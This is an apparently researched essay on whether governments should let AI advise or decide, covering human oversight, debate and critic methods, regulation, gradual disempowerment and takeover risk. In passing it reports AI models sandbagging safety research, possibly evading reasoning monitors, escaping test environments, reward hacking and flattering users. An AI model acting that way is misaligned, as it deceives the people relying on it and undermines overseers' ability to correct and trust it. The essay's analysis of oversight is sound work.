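| 70% | 78.5% |
| 90% | 89.5% |
| 99% | 94.5% |

A person who can improve on a poor AI system's advice will make an excellent system's advice worse, because it contains few mistakes to correct and many good recommendations to wrongly overrule.

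This treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in government. An overseer who spoils twenty small decisions but stops a plan that would have closed a district's only hospital has done more good than harm. Overseers of a very accurate system should probably spend their time on the few decisions that could do the most damage and leave its routine advice alone.

The experiments in the meta-analysis are also old by the standards of AI, and most involved short tasks. Today's systems are more accurate, so they will outperform people more often. But nobody has measured whether officials or AI systems give better answers to large policy questions.

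### People need to see the results

A newer analysis of the same research gives more reason for hope. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants usually had very little chance to learn. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on the right answers.

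Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its advice. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better. This makes sense because an explanation on its own mainly makes advice more convincing, but people who also see the results can learn which explanations tend to come with mistakes.

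The second figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also warn that people learn little from feedback when it is late or noisy, as it usually is in government.

### Why a policy is harder to check than a proof

Policy advice mixes several kinds of claim, so no single check can cover all of it the way a program can check a whole proof. For example, an AI system might advise a health ministry to move a tenth of its hospital budget to midwives, and predict 400 fewer newborn deaths a year.

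| What the advice assumes | How to check it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The studies it cites exist and support it | Read them | Hours |
| The sums are right | Repeat the calculation | Hours |
| The districts can find enough midwives | Ask the districts | Weeks |
| More midwives would prevent deaths here | Run a trial with a comparison group | Years |
| The lives saved justify longer waits in hospital | No test can settle this | |

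Officials have missed invented references in government reports, even though references and sums are the easiest things to check. Waiting for results isn't a good check either. If newborn deaths usually vary by 600 from one year to the next, a fall of 400 after a change based on AI advice could easily be chance, and a rise of 200 wouldn't prove that the advice was wrong.

LLMs are particularly weak on local facts. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six LLMs 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked them to write the likely official justification for each. An AI judge scored the answers against the real documents, and the best three models averaged about 4.6 out of 5. They did well on standard laws, such as those that put EU directives into effect, but when a proposal arose from particular local politics, the models made up plausible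 reasons.

The models were weaker than the best of late 2026, and a government's official justification isn't always its real one. Still, the pattern is worrying for advice to poor countries, because the text that models learn from covers their politics and institutions much less. An official who reads only the finished answer can't easily tell which parts of it are guesses.

### Using AI to check AI

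If people can't check AI advice on their own, other AI systems might help them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges between them. The researchers hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to refute, so the judge could reach the right answer without knowing as much as the debaters.

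Debate between LLMs has helped people answer reading comprehension questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), LLMs argued over questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

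The benefit of debate is less clear when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, using weaker LLMs as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser arguing for an answer that might be wrong. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but this second comparison gave mixed results on mathematics, logic and similar questions.

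A simpler method is to have one model criticise another's work. OpenAI tried this with computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The critic model found more bugs than the paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

Both methods could improve advice to a ministry. A critic could point out that the evidence for midwives comes from countries with better roads, or that the comparison province had a measles outbreak. Officials could then check that objection instead of wondering whether the whole plan is wrong. But no debater can quote how many deaths a policy will prevent, and researchers don't seem to have tested debate on policies whose results they later measured.

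RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which an LLM drafted a strategy to reduce violent crime, then revised it over several rounds in response to criticism from simulated people with different interests. The final strategy was more detailed and fitted the evidence better than one the LLM wrote in a single attempt, but RAND considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion. Simulated residents can raise objections that officials had forgotten, but they can't report current problems on an actual housing estate, such as broken street lights.

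AI checkers may also miss the same things as the system they check, because commercial models learn from similar text. Lucau and Voicu make this point about their own AI judge. If neither model has the information that a district's only road floods every spring, their agreement is no evidence that the advice accounts for the flooding. Asking someone who lives there helps more than using models from different companies, which probably helps a little.

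### Advisers that flatter or hold back

LLMs can also give bad advice by agreeing too readily. They are prone to this because people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, and those ratings shape the models' training. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone. In their experiments, people trusted the flattering model more and thought its answers were better.

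A minister's satisfaction with an AI adviser is therefore a poor measure of its advice. Staff can reduce the problem by asking the AI for the best case against a plan before telling it who supports the plan. They can also have two people ask the question from opposite sides, and give little weight to a recommendation that changes with the person asking.

Good questions won't help if the system isn't doing its best work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, compared with 16% in matched tasks described as making AI more capable. A ministry therefore can't assume that a weak answer is the best the system could give. Monitoring the system's written reasoning is only a partial check, because OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT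 6 Astra* warns that such models could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions.

### Conditions for using AI as an adviser

Officials who use AI advice need the power to refuse it and enough time to do so. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An official who has to clear 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Counting refusals doesn't show whether officials are checking the advice, because the near-total compliance in Sierra Leone could mean that the plans were good or that nobody scrutinized them. A ministry could check this by adding some known mistakes to the recommendations, counting how many its officials catch, and removing the rest before they take effect.

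Someone who knows the place should also see the advice before anyone acts on it. The Romanian experiment and the Kenyan business trial both suggest why. In the Kenyan trial, similar advice seemed to help strong businesses and hurt weak ones. A district nurse, for example, might know that no midwife will move to a village without a school for her children.

Before any expansion, a trial should test the officials and the system together. The hotel review results show that giving a person the final say over an accurate system can make the decisions less accurate. It also helps to test the officials alone, as Amsterdam in effect did before it dropped its welfare risk model.

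The trial has to measure the outcomes people care about. At Penda, AI improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans without a clear benefit to patients' health, so a ministry that checked only the notes and plans would have judged it a success. Measuring outcomes also gives officials feedback that helps them learn when to trust the system. If deaths will take years to change, officials can first check whether the midwives arrived and whether mothers came to see them, as long as they treat these measures as proxies.

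Ministries should prefer steps that they can reverse. They can learn almost as much from moving 1% of the hospital budget in a few districts as from moving 10% everywhere, and the smaller change is far easier to undo. Reversing a step also requires staff who can still do the work without AI. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients or the workload may have changed too, but this is a worrying drop for experienced doctors.

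People need a right of appeal when advice leads to a decision about them, because they know things that officials don't, such as whether they own a car. But Green points out that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know how to request one. So governments should also check a random sample of cases that nobody appealed. When an appeal exposes a fault in the method, they should correct every case it affected, which Australia failed to do with Robodebt.

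The last condition is evaluation by someone who neither sells the system nor chose to buy it. Green would go further and require an agency, before using an algorithm for an important decision, to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the report, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until it had approval.

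The full process seems right for systems that help refuse benefits or accuse people of fraud. A system that suggests where to send spare medicine should go through a much lighter one, because people could die during a year spent on approval.

### What current rules require

The European Union has the most detailed law on oversight. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what overseers should be able to do, such as understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. When a system identifies someone from their face or other physical traits, two qualified people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

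These rules were supposed to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, amended the act to delay them. The oversight rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as assessing who qualifies for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Annex III list doesn't seem to cover a system that advises a minister on a national health budget, although its mistakes could affect more people than those of a single benefits office.

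American federal agencies follow a memorandum, M-25-21, that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet requirements such as testing, monitoring and staff training, or stop using the AI, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The words "principal basis" leave a loophole of the kind Green describes, because an agency can say the AI was only one of several things an official considered.

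Two other documents deal directly with policymaking, but neither is binding. WHO's *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) recommends pilot projects, set points at which a person must decide, and audits after a system is in use. It also warns that relying on AI too much can weaken officials' ability to challenge it. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha of Stellenbosch University in South Africa propose control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. For example, a named person should answer for each decision, and officials should check what an LLM produces against the original sources. The researchers compare an LLM to a calculator that gives plausible answers instead of exact ones. The comparison is a useful warning about accuracy, but it leaves out the fact that LLMs can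 flatter their users.

| Condition | EU AI Act | US memorandum | WHO | Fourie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and time to refuse | Power, but no minimum time | Power and training, but no minimum time | Set points for human decisions | A named person answers for each decision |
| Local knowledge | Data must suit the setting | Feedback from users and the public | Local expertise alongside AI | Sources on groups the model neglects |
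| Trial before expansion | Testing by the developer | Testing before use | Pilot projects | Not required |
| Measured outcomes | Monitoring of the system | Monitoring of the system | Monitoring and audits | Not required |
| Reversible steps | Power to stop the system or reverse its output | Agencies must stop using systems that break the rules | Change or retire tools | Keep the ability to work without the LLM |
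| Right of appeal | An explanation of some decisions | Human review and appeal where appropriate | No specific procedure | No specific procedure |
| Independent evaluation | Developers mostly assess themselves | A reviewer inside the agency | Oversight teams from several fields | Not required |

The rules do much more to give people formal power over a system than to check whether they use it well. The US memorandum comes closest to requiring this check, because it tells agencies to assess the people who operate high-impact AI, but it doesn't make agencies measure how many of the system's mistakes those people catch. Testing overseers with planted mistakes and publishing the results would be a cheap way to measure this, and would show a government early if its overseers were approving the system's advice without checking it.

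## Should AI ever decide, and not only advise?

Checking advice takes time, and people sometimes do it badly, so a government might get better results by letting a good AI system decide. Pérez-Ortiz thinks AI should never replace policymakers. But public decisions range from setting a carbon tax to keeping a power grid running, and the arguments for and against letting AI decide apply very differently to each.

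### The case for delegation

Some decisions can't wait for a person. When a large power station fails, automatic equipment may have to cut off some customers within seconds to save the rest of the grid. If cases in an epidemic double every three days, a committee that meets weekly faces about five times as many cases at each meeting as at the last.

Software can also be more consistent than officials. An auditor can test it with thousands of invented applicants who differ only in surname, which would be impossible with a caseworker. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes, as Robodebt did.

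Another argument for letting AI decide is that an official choosing which company builds a clinic can take a bribe and software can't. But a company can still bribe the people who write the software's instructions, supply its data or decide when to overrule it.

### What a delay costs

The most emotional argument for delegation is that people die while officials deliberate. About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, or 13,400 a day. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to divide health budgets that would prevent 1% of these deaths, and officials take 90 days to review it. If the plan works, adopting it without the review would save about 12,000 more children.

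This assumes that clinics could carry out the plan from the first day and that officials would have approved it unchanged. The 1% is also invented, since nobody has measured such a benefit. And if some plans are harmful, reviews save lives too. Suppose a bad plan causes as many extra deaths a day as a good one prevents, until someone notices and reverses it after T days. If a fraction q of plans are bad and the review catches all of them, skipping it saves lives on average only when:

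90 × (1 − q) > T × q

| Time to notice and reverse a bad plan | Skip the review only if the share of bad plans is below |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 75% |
| 1 year | 20% |
| 10 years | 2.4% |

So it makes sense to act without waiting for review when mistakes show up quickly and people can reverse them. A faster review is often better still. If officials needed only nine days to review a plan, and a bad one would last a year, skipping the review would make sense only if fewer than 2.4% of plans were bad.

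### Bostrom's argument for hurrying

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it then increases life expectancy if:

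(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting could make the launch safer, but people would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest model of this trade-off, the best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, and m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under the formula is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is more than nine years. If a 20% risk falls by only a hundredth each year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting adds so little safety.

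Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, when researchers can test the actual system. He adds that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation counts only people alive today, although extinction would also prevent all future generations. Bostrom says he leaves them for later work. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He doubts most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

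Bostrom notes that x in the formula can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the formula would justify killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. Very few people would accept this, so average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters.

Even if Bostrom is right about timing, his argument does little to support letting AI make decisions. A system that proposes drugs to chemists could provide many of the medical benefits without authority to act. Bostrom himself says that an effective treatment for ageing, perhaps from less advanced AI, could justify waiting much longer for superintelligence.

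### What people lose when a system decides

Some mistakes are permanent, such as a child's death or the extinction of a species. People can also lose the ability to take back control. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI had used it for only a few months. After ten years of letting an AI system divide its budget, a ministry might have nobody left who could do that work.

Delegating decisions to AI also gives power to whoever runs the system. A minister who wants to favour one region normally needs the help of many officials, some of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. With an automated system, the minister might only need to change its instructions.

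The loss of democratic consent matters even when the results are good. Suppose a system reduces child deaths by closing village clinics and moving midwives to towns. If an elected council had done this, villagers could campaign against it and vote the council out. The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 that relying on algorithms could make public decisions less legitimate because people can't understand them or take part. Defenders of delegation can point out that voters already let central banks set interest rates, but parliaments can change a central bank's mandate and its governors have to explain themselves. Voters can consent to delegation in the same way, as long as they can withdraw their consent.

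### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling. They called this gradual disempowerment. Its starting point is that companies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most jobs, including management. Companies that still rely on people lose business to those that don't.
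2. Governments collect less tax from wages and more from companies that run AI. They also need fewer officials and soldiers, so they have less reason to keep citizens content.
3. AI produces more of what people read and watch, and may shape their opinions in ways that don't serve their interests.
4. These changes reinforce one another. People without wages have less money to campaign with, and a government that doesn't need their taxes can more easily ignore them.
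5. Eventually people can't reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes an unpleasant comparison between people and horses. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But people, unlike horses, can vote, own shares and go to court.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the theory leaves out resistance. Its feedback loops only make things worse, whereas he expects people to notice and organise against it, perhaps causing serious conflict. The welfare scandals give him some support, since lawsuits stopped Robodebt and the Dutch government resigned. But both took years and depended on governments still having to respect courts and voters, a constraint the theory predicts would weaken.

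Another objection is that the owners of AI systems will stay in control if the systems do what they want, because they could ask whether a decision would reduce their power. This is plausible, but it would leave everyone else at the owners' mercy, and for a poor farmer that might differ little from rule by AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes this as moving the alignment problem from the machines to the people who control them. Laws could protect everyone else if they still bound the owners after ordinary people had lost their bargaining power.

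### The risk of a sudden takeover

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so they learn to game the grading, which is called reward hacking. Systems that do this could be capable enough to prevent people from correcting them.

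Other experts doubt that AI will gain power at all. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* gives the example of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that the human drive to dominate comes from evolution and not from intelligence, so an intelligent machine needn't have it. The usual reply is that a system could seek power as a means to some other goal, just as a company might buy land only because it needs a site for a factory. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment show that today's systems can escape the limits their developers set.

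Nobody can settle this disagreement in advance. Giving an AI system control of money, laboratories or power grids therefore calls for caution, because it would make a takeover easier if Christiano is right.

### Do advisers turn into agents?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished four kinds of system. A tool, like ordinary software, isn't built to pursue goals. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad goals on its own. Against malaria, an oracle might tell a ministry where to send bed nets, a genie would order and deliver them when told to, and a sovereign would keep trying to eradicate the disease by whatever means it had. An oracle seems safer than a genie or a sovereign, but Bostrom warned that a reliable oracle could give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

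The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would turn AI systems that only advise into agents that act. If one trading firm lets its AI system buy and sell in milliseconds and another waits for a person to approve each trade, the first will usually get the better price. Agents can also learn faster because they choose which experiments to try and see the results. The AI industry's later shift from chatbots to agents fits this prediction well.

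A health ministry faces less competitive pressure to let AI decide than a company does, because no rival will put it out of business if it takes a week to set its budget. Armies and financial regulators face more, because their opponents may be using AI agents. In most ministries, the pressure is more likely to come from staff shortages and the cost of reviewing many cases.

An AI system that is only meant to advise can also, in effect, end up deciding without anyone changing the software. Officials may approve everything it recommends, or its advice may change events just by becoming public. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true.

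The distinction between advising and deciding is still useful because a person who has to approve a plan has a chance to stop it, as long as officials keep checking the advice.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building AI that can't easily become an agent, which they call Scientist AI. The system would have two parts, neither with a goal to pursue in the world. The first would produce theories that could explain the available data and judge how likely each one is. The second would use these theories to answer questions, giving its answers as probabilities.

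Researchers could use Scientist AI to design experiments, including experiments on safer ways to build more advanced AI. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm. For example, suppose an agent planned to reroute a vaccine delivery and Scientist AI estimated a 3% chance that the vaccines would spoil. A ministry that accepted a risk of only 1% could have the plan blocked automatically.

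To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, Bengio and colleagues also suggest having the system predict what would happen in an imaginary world where it didn't exist, so that steering events wouldn't make its predictions more accurate. But a minister often wants to know what will happen after the government acts on the answer, and such a prediction leaves out the answer's own effects.

Bengio and his colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because more computing power brings it closer to the single best solution of its training. This remains largely theoretical. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, but no Scientist AI that rivals the leading models seems to exist yet.

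A common criticism is that companies will prefer agents because they are more useful. The guardrail partly answers this, since companies could add it to their agents. In 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a deeper criticism in reply to a proposal for AI that would act only as a tool. He argued that a tool that recommends plans still has to search for them using some measure of what is good, and that people may not be able to see what is wrong with the result. So if an official asks a Scientist AI which plan would prevent the most recorded deaths, the question itself contains the same flawed target. Someone would also have to define harm for the guardrail and choose how much risk to accept.

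### Albania's AI minister

Albania seemed to go much further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, which covers what the government buys from private companies. He said it would award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* describes Diella's earlier role as a virtual assistant that helped people use government services online. The main opposition party called the appointment ridiculous and unconstitutional.

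Diella doesn't seem to have awarded any contract by itself. MIR Online reported that Diella wouldn't handle procurement alone. In an undated government announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister was still aiming to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. In November 2026 the government used Diella to present a new centralised purchasing system in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

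Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which will work on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually, contrary to the original plan. This is an improvement, because losing bidders have a reason to look for mistakes and the knowledge to find them.

Investigators are looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that developed Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Even if the allegations prove false, the argument about bribery has a weakness, because a corrupt agency could favour a company by slightly changing how the software scores bids. The public might also trust the result more because a machine produced it.

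### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 km above the ground, where it forms tiny reflective droplets. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had the same effect and cooled the world by roughly half a degree for about a year. The droplets fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them, possibly for a century or more.

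This task seems well suited to automation, and climate scientists have already tried automating it in simulations. Ben Kravitz, Douglas MacMartin and colleagues (2017) used a simple algorithm that checked the simulated climate each year and adjusted the releases at four latitudes. They designed it to control the average global temperature and the temperature differences between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles.

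Speed is a weak reason to let such a system decide, because people would have months to review each year's plan. The hardest decision is how cool the world should be. Russia might want a warmer climate than Bangladesh does, and a change that reduces heatwaves in one country could reduce rainfall in another. If a drought followed, nobody could be certain whether the programme had caused it. An algorithm can calculate how much sulphur dioxide a target requires, but governments would have to agree on the target.

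Switching the system off is normally the overseers' last resort, but here it could be disastrous. If the programme had been offsetting 1°C of warming and stopped suddenly, most of that warming could return within a decade or two. The world now warms by about a quarter of a degree per decade, so farmers and wildlife would have to adapt several times faster than they do today. Overseers would therefore need to be able to run the system themselves and keep the aircraft flying.

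Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this danger is easy to exaggerate. The droplets would last long enough to give countries several months to restart the programme, and governments could keep spare aircraft ready. But restarting it would also require people who could still calculate the releases without the system, after perhaps forty years of never needing to.
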